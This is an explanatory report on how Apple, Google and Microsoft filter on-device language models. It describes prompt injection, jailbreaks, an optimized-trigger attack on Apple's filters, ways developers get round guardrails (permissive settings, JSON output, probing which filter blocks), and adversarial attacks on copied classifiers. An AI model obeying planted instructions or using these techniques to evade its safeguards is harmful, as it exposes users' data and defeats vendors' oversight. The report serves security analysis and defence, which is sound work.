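# Security of on-device language models in consumer operating systems

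## How an operating system runs a language model and checks its text

An on-device language model runs on the user's own phone or computer rather than on a company's servers, as a cloud model does. A language model generates text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or a fragment of one) is likely to come next and adding it to the passage. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers adjusted during training that store what the model has learned. Models that fit on a phone have a few billion of them. Apple, Google and Microsoft now supply on-device models with their operating systems. These models summarize messages and rewrite drafts, and other companies' apps can call them.

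A language model can produce abusive or dangerous text, and it can follow instructions that a stranger has planted in an email or web page. Vendors therefore add guardrails, which are measures meant to keep a model's behaviour within limits. Safety training is a guardrail inside the model that makes it refuse certain requests or soften its answers to them. Filters are guardrails outside the model. An input filter inspects text before it reaches the model, and an output filter inspects the answer before it reaches the app. On a phone or laptop, the model and its filters share memory and battery with the user's other open apps, so the filters, like the model, have to be small.

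### A service that apps share

A developer can include a model file in an app. The developer then chooses the model, when to replace it, and whether to add filters. A phone with five such apps stores five models. Alternatively, the operating system can store the model as a service, and apps send it text through an interface that the system's vendor controls.

On Android the service is AICore. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, a guide for app developers, describes a shared Gemini Nano model that every app on the phone can use without downloading its own. AICore rejects requests from apps that aren't in the foreground, and it returns an error to apps that send too many requests in a short time or exceed a longer-term battery quota. AICore also delivers new versions of the model, which Google's *Gemini Nano* lists as a benefit for developers.

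Apple opened its on-device model to outside developers in 2025 with the Foundation Models framework, a code library that Apple (2025) says gives them "direct access" to the model. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) observed a MacBook Pro running macOS 27 using its built-in file traces, system log and power counters. He found that apps reach the model only through a system service, which opens sessions with separate model processes that run under a system account.

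Windows works in much the same way for an app. The app checks that the model is ready, creates an object in its own code that refers to the model, and passes text to the model. Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* shows this in a few lines of code. The model comes with Windows updates.

The arrangement moves control from the app's developer to the vendor. Simon lists as a drawback of Apple's model that developers can't pin it to one version or tune it. *Rotten Apples*, a research post from RSAC, the company behind the RSA computer-security conference, explains that the arrangement also helps security, because the operating system can enforce policies at the one interface every call has to pass through. As far as RSAC's researchers know, neither users nor apps can read Apple's weights in plain form. They also point out that a model used by so many apps is a more attractive target. A trick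 that works in one app has a fair chance of working in another, because both use the same model and filters.

### The current models

In June 2026, Apple announced the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models (AFM), which it built in collaboration with Google. Two of the five models run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses all of them in every computation. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. Its full set of parameters stays in flash storage, which is slower than working memory and also holds files and photos. A small dense block processes the prompt and selects groups of parameters, called experts, which the system copies into working memory. The system repeats the selection periodically as the answer grows.

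Simon found the experts in a 4.95 GB file, which works out to about two bits for each of the 20 billion parameters, where training commonly uses sixteen. Storing a model's weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a device is called quantization. Even so, Core Advanced needs 12 GB of memory. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026), that limited it at its announcement to the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, the Vision Pro with an M5 chip, and recent iPads and Macs with enough memory. The standard iPhone 17 has 8 GB and cannot run Core Advanced, but most AI features of iOS 27 run on it and on phones as old as the iPhone 15 Pro.

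Google's newest on-device model is Gemini Nano 4. *Optimize your apps for the next generation of Samsung Galaxy devices* (Imtiaz and Montemayor, 2026) announced it for Samsung's foldable phones in July. A month later, *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* (Li) reported Google's first list of phones that have it: four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables. It is based on Gemma 4, an open model whose weights anyone can download. Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* describes two sizes for Android, E4B for harder tasks and E2B, which runs three times as fast.

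Google's *Gemma 4* lists these two models at an "effective" 4 billion and 2 billion parameters. Both models contain large tables with entries for every token, one table for each layer of the network. Google explains that the effective count is much smaller than the total because the software only looks values up in these tables.

Phones released earlier run earlier versions of the model. The Pixel 9 series runs nano-v2, and the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 series run nano-v3. Google (2026) reported that Gemini Nano had reached over 140 million devices by April, before the first Nano 4 phone went on sale. A single Android app may therefore send its requests to any of three generations of the model, depending on the phone.

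The Windows model, Phi Silica, runs on the neural processing unit, a chip for neural network arithmetic, in computers that Microsoft markets as Copilot+ PCs. Microsoft also offers a preview that runs on graphics chips, so the model is no longer limited to Copilot+ PCs. Microsoft's developer guide doesn't give a parameter count. Microsoft's *KB5096570*, an update notice for computers with AMD processors, lists Phi Silica as version 1.2604.515.0.

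In June, Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) announced two successors to the current Windows model. Aion 1.0 Instruct is smaller and faster than the current model, and Aion 1.0 Plan is a 14-billion-parameter model that can call tools and manage files. Microsoft said it would release both within months and build Plan into Windows on capable machines.

### The path of one request

Take a mail app with a button that summarizes a long message. When the user taps it, roughly the following happens:

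1. The app joins its own instruction (summarize this in three lines) to the text of the message and passes both to the system interface. Android and Windows also offer ready-made summarizing functions, to which the app need pass only the message.
2. The system service accepts the request, or refuses it, for instance because the app has used up its quota.
3. The input filter inspects the text. If it classes the text as unsafe, the call ends with an error and the model never runs.
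4. The model processes the instruction and the message as one sequence of tokens and writes a summary. Safety training takes effect here, since the model may produce a refusal instead.
5. The output filter inspects the summary. If the summary fails, the app receives an error and no text.
6. The app displays the summary, or does whatever else its developer has programmed it to do with the result.

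The evidence for this sequence is stronger for some systems than for others. Google publishes a diagram of AICore that shows a safety stage before and after the model. Microsoft's sample code limits violent content in the prompt, which is one of several filter options available to Windows developers. Apple says it uses guardrail models for particular languages and safety training in many languages, but the evidence for the order of steps on its devices comes from outside researchers. Researchers at RSAC concluded that one filter checks the input and another checks the output, both within a single call that an app cannot split up. They knew of no way to prompt the model without going through these filters.

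Simon's system log is consistent with this. It showed a separate safety process holding two models of 300 million parameters each. Judging by their names, one classifies text for safety and the other guards against unsafe images. Their tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, is separate from the main model's and smaller. The log also included the names of a list of forbidden output tokens and a configuration for output safety, but didn't show which process runs them. All this comes from one Mac, and the roles are partly inferred from the names, so the evidence that these parts exist is stronger than the evidence for exactly what they do. Shortly after a long request, the safety process held 0.7 GiB of the 2.0 GiB of memory that Apple's models occupied together, a large share for filters with a small fraction of the main model's parameters.

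The trouble starts in step 4, when the developer's instruction and the stranger's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Software can put markers around each part, and training can teach the model to prioritize the developer's part, but this priority is a learned tendency that ordinary code does not enforce.

### What local processing protects

Running the model and checking its text on the device protects the user's data. The message and its summary need not go to a server, so no server operator can store them or lose them in a breach. The feature also works without a connection. On Android, Google adds further restrictions. AICore isolates each request, keeps no record of the input or output after processing them, and has no direct access to the internet. It downloads new models through a separate open-source component, Private Compute Services.

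These assurances cover only the call to the model, not the rest of the app. A mail app, for example, can send a summary anywhere over its own internet connection. An app may also combine local and cloud models. Google offers developers a hybrid interface that passes a request to a Gemini model in the cloud when Gemini Nano is unavailable. On Apple's systems, an app can choose Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests too large for the device. Apple promises that user data sent there is not stored or shared with anyone, including Apple.

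Keeping data off a server also does not stop the sender of an email from getting text to the model. The email arrives normally, and the app passes its text to the model because the user asked for a summary.

### Attackers and harms

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the developer's or the user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the text into the app, for example by telling a translation app to do something other than translate. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email, a web page or a PDF. RSAC's researchers call indirect injection the most common and practical way to attack applications built on language models.

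A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce text its guardrails forbid. Jailbreaks overlap with injections, since someone may type a direct injection to obtain forbidden text. But an injection overrides the developer's choice of task, while a jailbreak overrides the vendor's limits on content. An injected instruction can therefore succeed without violating any content limit.

These terms involve two kinds of attacker. One is the device's own user, who can try a hundred wordings in an evening and see immediately which ones produce an error. The other writes text that the model will read, never touches the victim's device, and may get only one attempt. But this attacker can practice first, because anyone can buy a phone or laptop with the same model and filters.

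There are also two kinds of harm. The model may produce forbidden text, or it may cause an action or disclosure that the user did not want. When the device's user extracts forbidden text, the damage depends partly on what they could get elsewhere. Gemma 4 is free to download, and running it in other software avoids AICore's filters. The harm is more serious if the user is a child or if the app's developer is responsible for the output. Under Google's guide, developers are "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps. Unwanted actions are less of a concern when the attacker is the device's user, who usually already has authority over the mail and files on it.

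Either harm can be worse when someone other than the user writes the text that the model reads. The forbidden text might be an insult in a summary, or a false warning that the user must log in at a certain address, shown where the user expects the app's own words. RSAC's researchers tested this case. They say the attacker must make the model carry out the planted task and also keep both the planted text and the model's answer from triggering the filters. The researchers did both on Apple's model in 2025, and Apple has since hardened its systems against the method.

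Whether the author can cause an action depends on the app. A summarizer that only displays text cannot forward mail, whatever the model writes. According to RSAC's researchers, the limit depends on which data and functions the developer has opened to the model and on any defences the developer has added. Vendors are now letting models do more. Google's toolkit includes a component that lets Gemini Nano call an app's tools several times in a row, and Microsoft designed Aion 1.0 Plan to manage files and direct other agents.

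Suppose the mail app gives its model a tool for sending messages, and an incoming email contains a polite request to forward last month's invoice to a new address. A filter that scores text for profanity and violence would let the request through because it contains neither. It would also let through the model's reply, a well-formed instruction to the mail tool, for the same reason.

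## What Apple, Google and Microsoft document about their filters

Whether a real filter would stop the request to forward an invoice depends on what its vendor designed it to detect. Apple, Google and Microsoft describe their filters to app developers in very different levels of detail. Microsoft publishes four categories of harm and the limits a developer can set for each. Apple documents an error and one alternative setting. Google describes its layers of protection but names no categories of harm.

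### Apple's guardrails

Apple's filters are on by default. In the 2025 conference talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, an Apple safety engineer explained that the filters check both the model's input and its output. The input includes the developer's instructions, the prompts and any tool calls, in which the model asks the app to run a function such as a database search. Checking the output means the filters can still catch a harmful answer when someone has worded the prompt to get past the input check. Apple's reference page *SystemLanguageModel* calls the filters guardrails and defines them as controls that "flag sensitive content from model input and output". Neither source lists the kinds of content that count as sensitive.

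Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) adds that the company filtered profanity and unsafe material out of its training data. It also lists locale-specific evaluation as a safeguard (a locale is a language and a region). In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee wrote that a device's locale also influences its guardrails, so the same prompt may pass on a phone set to one language and fail when the language is changed.

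When a filter blocks text, the app receives an error called a guardrail violation. In another forum thread, *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, Ziqiao Chen of Apple's developer relations team explained that the error means the system judged that the prompt might contain "sensitive or unsafe content". Chen suggested removing sensitive words or, if the prompt is short, adding detail. The error apparently doesn't identify the kind of content, since one developer asked Apple to include that information. Apple leaves it to the app to explain the failure. A feature that runs without a user request can ignore the error, while one the user started should show a message or offer an alternative.

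Developers can also choose a more permissive setting, which Apple calls permissive content transformations, when they create the model object in code. It suits apps that rework existing text, such as a news reader that summarizes a report of a murder. In the thread on restrictive guardrails, where developers complained that the filters blocked harmless text, an Apple staff member recommended the setting for summarizing news and said that it turns the guardrails off. *Safety and Best Practices*, a chapter of a guide written by a developer, describes a milder effect, in which the setting changes the conditions under which the system returns an error or attempts a safer version of the text. Apple's staff are better placed to know, but the two accounts leave some doubt about whether any filter still runs in this mode.

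The model's safety training applies with or without the permissive setting, and the app receives a different error when the model refuses a prompt than when the filter blocks one. In *Foundation Models*, a forum post about a beta version of iOS 27, the developer of a health app reported that the model refused every prompt after the update. The permissive setting made no difference because the filter was already letting the prompts through.

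The permissive setting works only when the app asks for plain text. Many apps instead use guided generation, in which the framework fits the answer into a data structure that the developer defines, such as a record with fields for a name and a date of birth. The default guardrails then apply even if the developer has chosen the permissive setting. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the developer of a snooker app cites Apple's documentation for this rule and describes running into it. The default filters blocked a question about a player whose surname is Trump. With the permissive setting and plain text, the model looked the player up through the app's tool and answered. With guided generation, the filters blocked the question again, although the permissive setting was still on.

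The restriction is easy to work around. The developer's guide recommends asking for plain text written as JSON, a common text format for structured data, and having the app convert it afterwards. The rule depends on the type of answer the app requests, so an app can get much the same data either way. The snooker app's model also called a tool under the permissive setting, so that setting isn't confined to apps that only display text. It is unclear whether any filter checked that call.

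These settings are in the app's code, so the sender of an email can't change them. But anyone who can write a small app for their own Mac can choose the permissive setting in it. Getting past the filters may then take one line of code, and the remaining obstacle is the model's safety training.

Apple's framework also keeps the developer's instructions separate from prompts, and Apple trained the model to obey instructions over prompts. Apple tells developers never to put user input or other untrusted text in the instructions. The engineer in the 2025 talk added that even carefully written safety instructions are "not bulletproof".

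This ranking has only two levels. Suppose the mail app lets its user ask questions about a message. The developer's instructions go in the upper level, while the user's question and the stranger's message both go in the prompt, which is the lower level. The ranking therefore doesn't place the user's question above the stranger's message.

Apple suggests that developers limit what a prompt can do by placing the user's words inside a prompt the developer has written or, for complete control, by offering a fixed list of prompts. Developers can also add a list of forbidden keywords or train a separate classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Apple compares all these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a problem gets through only if the holes in every slice line up.

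The guardrails setting belongs to Apple's on-device model. Apple's *Foundation Models*, the index to the framework's documentation, shows that apps can now use the same framework to reach Private Cloud Compute, other companies' server models, and open models that run on the device. In *Foundation Models*, a listing of forum posts, a developer working with pages about shipwrecks says that the Private Cloud Compute model has no guardrails setting. After a request was blocked, the developer changed it to ask only for an "OK". The model answered, so the developer concluded that the pages had passed the input filter and that the output filter had blocked the extracted facts.

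### Google's three layers

Google's fullest account of its filters is *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, October 2024), which describes three layers of protection. Google gives every Gemini model, including Gemini Nano, safety training. It adds safety examples when it adapts the model to a particular app. AICore then applies safety filters to the prompt and to the result before the app receives the result.

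The adaptation uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small block of extra weights for one task and leaves the main model unchanged. Training for a narrow task can weaken the safety training a model already has. Google therefore includes safety data chosen for the app's use, to "preserve and even enhance" the model's safety features. On Windows, developers can train LoRA blocks for Phi Silica themselves, so they choose the training data.

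Zhang and Couque say AICore's filters stop unsafe content "without any loss in quality", but they give no measurements. In its general guidance on safeguards for generative AI, which isn't specific to AICore, Google warns developers that safety classifiers block some harmless text and pass some unsafe text, and that moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If AICore's filters are classifiers of this kind, they face the same trade-off, and the claim of no loss would need figures to support it.

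Google's current *Gemini Nano* page still mentions the safety filters and refers developers to the 2024 post for more on privacy and safety. It doesn't name categories of harm, describe any setting for the filters, or specify what an app receives when they block something. Google has expanded what the model can do through an app since 2024, and the page covers newer functions, including the component that runs several tool calls in a row, but it doesn't describe the filters more fully.

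The page also describes how an app can manage its own chat history, labelling each entry as from the user or the model. It mentions no separate label for the developer's instructions or for a document that the user wants summarized, though Google may provide one elsewhere in its developer reference. If these are the only two labels, a developer would have to put both the task and the stranger's email under "user", without even the two-level ranking that Apple offers.

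### Microsoft's categories and severity levels

Microsoft calls its filtering content moderation and modelled it on Azure AI Content Safety, its cloud filtering service. The 2025 guide to content moderation from Microsoft defines four categories, and one passage can fall into several:

- Hate covers attacks on, or discriminatory language about, a person or group because of an attribute of the group.
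- Sexual content ranges from anatomy and romantic relationships to sexual assault.
- Violence covers physical actions meant to injure, kill or damage, and also descriptions of weapons.
- Self-harm covers physical actions meant to injure one's own body or end one's life.

The filter assigns a severity level, and the developer sets the highest level to allow. Each category has separate limits for prompts and responses. For example, an app that summarizes crime reports could accept fairly violent text as input but hold the summary to a stricter limit. The default limit is "medium".

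The guide says that "medium" allows levels 0 to 3, but it says elsewhere that the system currently blocks level 3 and above, so a developer can't tell from it whether a passage at level 3 is blocked. It also describes the "high" setting as unavailable, yet its sample code sets the limit for sexual content in prompts to high. The guide doesn't specify what the app receives after a block.

In a more recent application card for Phi Silica, which describes the model's uses and limits, Microsoft clarifies that developers can loosen the filters, but the system won't return content at the highest severity under any setting. Microsoft also acknowledges that moderation may block harmless text that resembles a sensitive topic, and advises developers to check for this when they test an app.

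The card also covers streaming, in which an app displays an answer while the model is still writing it. The system runs its safety checks more often with streaming than without it, when the model writes in larger chunks, and the extra checks slow the answer a little. Filtering is also harder because the checks must judge an incomplete answer, and the user may have read the opening words before the model produces the sentence that makes the answer unacceptable.

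Microsoft is the most direct of the three companies about prompt injection. In its transparency note for Phi Silica, it writes that the model may be susceptible to prompt injection and jailbreaks, and that content filters "mitigate but do not eliminate this risk". It recommends that developers test their apps with deliberate misuse, keep moderation on in user-facing apps, and avoid relying on automatic moderation alone. It also calls abuse monitoring essential. Windows sends no prompts or answers to Microsoft during processing, so the app's developer has to do this monitoring, and should log text only with the user's informed consent.

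The documented designs compare as follows.

| | Apple | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the filters check | Instructions, prompts, tool calls and output | Prompt and output | Prompt and output |
| Categories of harm | None listed in the talk or reference page | None listed | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm |
| Settings a developer can change | Default or permissive guardrails; permissive applies to plain text only | None described | A severity limit for each category, with separate limits for prompt and output |
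| What the app receives after a block | A guardrail error; a different error if the model itself refuses | Not specified on the *Gemini Nano* page | Not specified in the moderation guide |
| Protection by source of text | Safety training that ranks instructions above prompts | None described | None described |
| Separate injection detector | None described | None described | None described |

### Harmful content and unauthorized instructions

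A filter that follows Microsoft's definitions should give the planted invoice request the lowest severity in all four categories, so the request would get through even if a developer set every limit to its strictest value. Those settings might also block text that poses no threat to a user's mailbox, such as a newspaper's account of a stabbing.

The request is dangerous because of who wrote it and what the app may do next. If the user typed the same words into a mail assistant, they would be an ordinary command. A filter that scores only the words must give both cases the same score. To distinguish them, a check would also need information about where the text came from and what the user had authorized. Apple's filters inspect tool calls, but Apple describes the filters as a check for harmful content, so its description gives no reason to expect them to block the model's request to the mail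 tool.

Content filters can stop some injections, such as planted text meant to put an insult in a summary. Microsoft's word "mitigate" is fair for these cases. It is much less accurate when an attacker wants a file, a payment or a changed calendar entry, because the attacker can request these in inoffensive language.

Apple compares its safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which work together only if their holes are in different places. Two filters that both look for offensive content will miss the same attacks, those that contain nothing offensive, and so will a list of forbidden keywords. Apple's ranking of instructions above prompts works differently because it concerns whose text the model should follow, but the model learns this ranking in training and may not always apply it.

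A vendor could train another classifier to detect injections. It might look for typical wording, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions, or for any command in text the app has marked as data. The invoice request would be hard to classify even then, because people constantly send legitimate emails asking the recipient to forward, pay, sign or reply. The classifier would have to distinguish requests meant for the user from requests meant for the model, and an attacker can write a sentence that works as both.

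None of the developer documents discussed here describes such a detector for an on-device model. Apple's framework index lists a single article under "Safety", on handling sensitive input and output, although Apple published guidance on injection in 2026. Microsoft's transparency note lists injection as a risk and content moderation as the filter against it. A detector may still exist, because a company can ship a component without documenting it, or document it on a page for another audience.

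Google's *safety guidance* for the cloud version of Gemini covers prompt injection and harmful-content settings under separate headings. It compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. The guidance also recommends giving the model a narrower task where possible, such as expanding the user's outline of an email instead of composing the whole reply. That would help against the invoice request, because a model that can only expand an outline cannot send anything.

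### An audit of the public documents

Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, provide a method for deciding how much a vendor's document proves. Both work for Google. They used only public documents to audit privacy controls and did not score content filters. They also ask what happens when a model calls a tool, which overlaps with the invoice problem.

They grade evidence on a scale of four:

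- E1 is a statement of policy, such as a promise not to keep data.
- E2 is a description of how a feature works, or a configuration that outsiders can inspect.
- E3 is a record of the system actually running, or a completed evaluation of limited scope.
- E4 is a full set of tests, including attempts that the control should block, a statement of what the tests cover, and repeat tests after updates.

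A separate score, from 0 to 3, rates the control itself. Level 0 requires positive evidence that the control is missing, level 1 is a broad or nominal control, level 2 is a control specific to the feature, and level 3 is an enforced control supported by E4 evidence. If the documents don't address a control, its score is "undetermined".

Chung and Badhe applied this audit to four systems: Apple's on-device model, in the form Apple opened to developers in 2025; single requests to Apple's Private Cloud Compute; Google's AICore with Gemini Nano; and Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that saves and indexes snapshots of the screen. They did not assess Phi Silica, the Windows language model.

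| Control | Apple on-device model | Private Cloud Compute | AICore and Gemini Nano | Microsoft Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting which data the feature uses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping contexts apart and restraining inference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory and deletion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tool calls and transfers to other systems | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Accountability and review of changes | Undetermined | 1 | Undetermined | 1 |

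No system reached level 3 on any control. Six of the twenty entries were undetermined, including the entire row on tool calls and transfers. For that row, level 1 requires the user or an administrator to confirm the action, or the system to give notice of it. Level 2 requires a notice at the moment the model uses a tool. Level 3 requires a component that blocks disclosures outside the task and keeps records an auditor can inspect. For Apple's on-device model, the documents do not specify what notice the framework gives when it passes the model's request to a tool.

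Chung and Badhe's audit also uses Apple's ranking of instructions above prompts as the basis for scoring how well the on-device model keeps contexts apart. The model received level 1 on E2 evidence. Chung and Badhe thus accepted the ranking as a documented design, and the score doesn't measure how often the model follows it.

The scores apply to components, and adding a tool changes what an auditor has to examine. Chung and Badhe consider a version of Apple's system in which an app supplies a mail tool. An auditor would then also have to assess the recipient, the contents of the message, the notice to the user and the app's own storage. Even if Apple documented its part fully, the whole workflow would remain undetermined until someone examined the mail tool.

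They also specify tests that a later audit could run. One counts the tool calls whose recipient, source or effect goes beyond what the user intended, and divides them by the number of opportunities to make a call. This would measure the invoice problem directly, whereas a count of violent or hateful answers would miss it. In a worked example, a meeting agenda from an untrusted source contains an instruction to send a confidential note to an outside address, and the auditor checks whether that text caused the assistant to add a recipient. If the system refuses and logs the refusal, that is E3 evidence about a single attempt, and level 3 would require many more.

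Chung and Badhe didn't run these tests or inspect any software on a device. Their documents have different cut-off dates, July 2026 for Apple's on-device model and Recall, and September for the other two. Chung and Badhe warn against using the scores to rank vendors.

Chung and Badhe's scores call for caution because they work for Google and were scoring its product beside those of its competitors. In a trial of the method, one author and a Google colleague each scored the four systems and agreed on 19 of 20 entries. Chung and Badhe don't treat this as a measure of reliability, partly because 12 of the entries belonged to controls on which every system got the same result. The two scorers disagreed only on accountability for AICore, which the author scored at level 1 and the colleague left undetermined. The published audit uses the less favourable result.

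On the same scale, Microsoft's severity limits and Google's diagram of AICore are E2 evidence because they describe a design. Records of the filters running would be E3, and the vendors' descriptions contain none. Microsoft says it has released no evaluation metrics for Phi Silica. Neither Apple's talk nor Zhang and Couque's post reports what share of harmful text the filters catch or what share of harmless text they block. The documents can establish what a vendor says it built and which settings it offers, but not how accurate the filter is, how it responds to text written to defeat it, or whether the version on a particular phone matches a description published two years earlier.

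Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A developer with a suitable Windows PC could find out what happens at level 3 by sending the model passages of increasing severity. Apple's and Google's filters are harder to test because testers have no published list of categories and must infer the rules from the software's responses or the files on the device.

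## What inspection of the shipped files shows

A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps the weights and filters there. It can also count each customer's requests and close the account of anyone who keeps probing for weaknesses. When the company ships the model and filters on a phone or laptop instead, anyone who buys the device can copy any readable files and test them for as long as they like.

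Unlimited testing helps an attacker because every filter makes some errors. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request independently has a 1% chance of getting past a filter. The chance that at least one of *n* rewordings succeeds is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 95% for 300 rewordings. The vendor sees none of the failed attempts, and the attacker sends the victim only the wording that worked. AICore's quotas would slow an attacker who tested through an Android app, but they don't apply to a copy of a model or filter running in other software.

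An attacker who can read the weights has white-box access and can replace much of this guessing with calculation. During training, software calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change to each weight would alter the model's error, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. An attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient for the input instead, to find which changes to an image or sentence would increase the error most.

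Vendors can encrypt the files, but the device has to decrypt a model before running it. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that someone with full control of the device can capture the model as it loads. Preventing this would require protected hardware that keeps the decrypted weights inaccessible to the device's owner even while the model runs.

### Apple's override files

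In mid-2025, a GitHub user called BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies of safety files from Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features. Apple calls these files overrides. A Mac needs the decryption key to apply their rules, so a user who controls the Mac can recover the key from the running software.

The overrides are fixed rules, unlike the learned filters that run beside them. Each rule gives an exact phrase or a pattern that covers several spellings. The system can reject matching text, or delete or replace the matching words. The rules are in separate files for particular features, so a phrase that the system rejects in one feature may be allowed in another.

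A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, trebligdivad, found that one file contained many rules for avoiding the subject of death, along with rules that correct the capitalization of Apple's brand names. Another commenter there noticed that the rules didn't seem to include "unalive", a slang word for suicide that people use to get around moderation on social media. The same person suggested that the published list consisted largely of racial terms, politicians' names and politically charged words such as "immigrant".

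Apple's filters blocked a question about a snooker player called Trump. A rule against politicians' names would explain this, but a learned classifier could make the same mistake, and the app receives the same error either way.

The overrides reveal very little about the learned classifiers. They don't contain the classifiers' weights, their training examples or the score at which they block a passage. A classifier can also block a sentence that contains none of the listed phrases. The lists therefore can't be used to calculate what share of harmful text Apple's filters catch, or how much harmless text they block.

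Earlier files give some indication of the categories. In August 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a prompt from Apple's shipped files for classifying image requests as safe or unsafe. It listed twelve unsafe categories, including violence, hate, self-harm, drugs and weapons, and was more specific than Apple's documentation. The list didn't include prompt injection, but the prompt covered only image requests, where an attacker would usually gain less from an injection.

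Finding a rule or prompt in a file doesn't prove that the system uses it. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* said it was unclear whether the 2024 prompts produced the results users saw. A file might be left over from a test or apply only in another language. On Chung and Badhe's scale, the overrides are E2 evidence, a configuration that outsiders can inspect. To reach E3, someone would have to submit a listed phrase to the matching feature and record what happened.

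The published files are also old. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, Apple's staff told developers that they were changing the guardrails to reduce false positives, or harmless passages that a filter blocks. Apple then hardened its systems in version 26.4, released in March 2026, after RSAC reported its attack. Developers in *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, a thread on Apple's forum, noticed more refusals after that release, and one suspected a change in the safety classifier. Simon's log of macOS 27 still contained a reference to a list of forbidden output tokens, so Apple probably still uses fixed lists of some kind. The log didn't show whether the entries match those from 2025.

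### Offline tests of copied filters

Researchers have gone further with two smaller filters, one from Google and one from Apple, which they could copy and test directly. Both are classifiers that the vendors shipped to consumers, though neither guards a language model.

The Google filter belongs to SafetyCore, an Android service introduced in November 2024. When someone receives an image that may contain nudity, Google Messages uses SafetyCore to blur it and show a warning. Guyomard and his coauthors, of the security firm Skyld, found the classifier unencrypted among the service's downloaded files on a Pixel 6. They recognized it by a short format identifier near the start of the file.

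Google had quantized the weights to 8-bit integers, which saves memory but prevents the usual gradient calculation. But the file also has to include two numbers, a scale *s* and a zero point *z*, that relate each integer to the original weight. For a stored integer *q*, the original weight is approximately *s*(*q* − *z*). With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 10, for example, a stored 60 becomes a weight of 1.0. Guyomard and colleagues used this formula to build a copy that allowed gradient calculations and behaved closely enough to the original for an attack, so quantization does not keep a model secret.

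The researchers then altered three harmless images by repeatedly adjusting each pixel to make the classifier more likely to detect explicit content. They limited the total change so that a person would hardly notice it. They prepared the images at exactly the size the classifier uses and avoided JPEG compression, which would have removed part of the change. Google Messages blurred all three images when they arrived on an Android phone. The same method can make an explicit image look harmless to the classifier, but the researchers chose not to illustrate this for ethical reasons. The published evidence is therefore stronger for false alarms than for explicit images getting through.

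Text is harder to attack in this way because a word can't be changed by 1%. But a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, so an attacker can calculate a useful change to those numbers and then search for tokens that nearly produce it. RSAC's researchers used optimization to find the trigger strings for their attack on Apple's model.

For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Agyemang, Asante and colleagues collected 1,137 model files and related items from Apple's operating systems. The models perform narrow tasks, such as predicting battery use or recognizing hand gestures, and don't include the Apple Intelligence language model. The researchers converted 155 compiled models into a form that ordinary desktop tools can run, and made over 82,000 test predictions in all.

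One SMS filter for Indian English correctly sorted all 20 test messages into promotions and transactions. Inserting invisible characters between the letters changed the filter's answer on 13 of them. On a virtual iPhone, the filter took 13 to 52 milliseconds per message, so an attacker could try the 300 rewordings in the earlier example in under 16 seconds.

The files for the US English version included its thresholds. The filter labels a message promotional only if its score reaches 0.85, and the accompanying lists of pattern rules are empty. An advertiser who knows this can edit a message until its score falls just below 0.85. Agyemang and colleagues couldn't find the component that converts text into numbers for this version, so they built a substitute. With the substitute, the invisible characters changed 14 of 20 answers. The researchers treat this as an approximate upper limit because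 the real component may behave differently.

Apple's SMS filters also labelled 8 or 9 of 10 phishing messages as transactional before the researchers altered them. The researchers wrote the messages themselves and recorded only the labels, so the test doesn't show where a phone would have put them. The result is unsurprising because the filters look for advertising, and phishing messages usually imitate those from a bank or delivery company.

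A device's owner may also be able to change a model. Agyemang and colleagues altered 16 bytes in a model that predicts how a user will interact with suggestions, and its answer changed on 7 of 8 test inputs. They found no check of the weights when the model ran. Apple keeps system files read-only, so the change required a jailbroken device, one whose owner has removed Apple's restrictions. A user could change a model this way to disable a filter on their own device, but a stranger who can only email the victim could not use this method to change the victim's files.

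### How far the language models' weights are exposed

RSAC's researchers believe that users and apps can't read Apple's weights, but they haven't proved it. The files are easy to find. In *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence* (2025), a question on Apple's support forum, a MacBook Air owner trying to save space listed a 1.5 GB disk image whose name identifies it as a language model with 3 billion parameters. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) reports that macOS 15.5 loads 23 disk images, totaling 7.2 GB, for its AI features. Neither source shows whether someone who copied these files could read the weights in them. Agyemang and colleagues could read parameters in 368 of the 1,137 items they collected, so Apple doesn't encrypt every model it ships. It may protect its language model more carefully.

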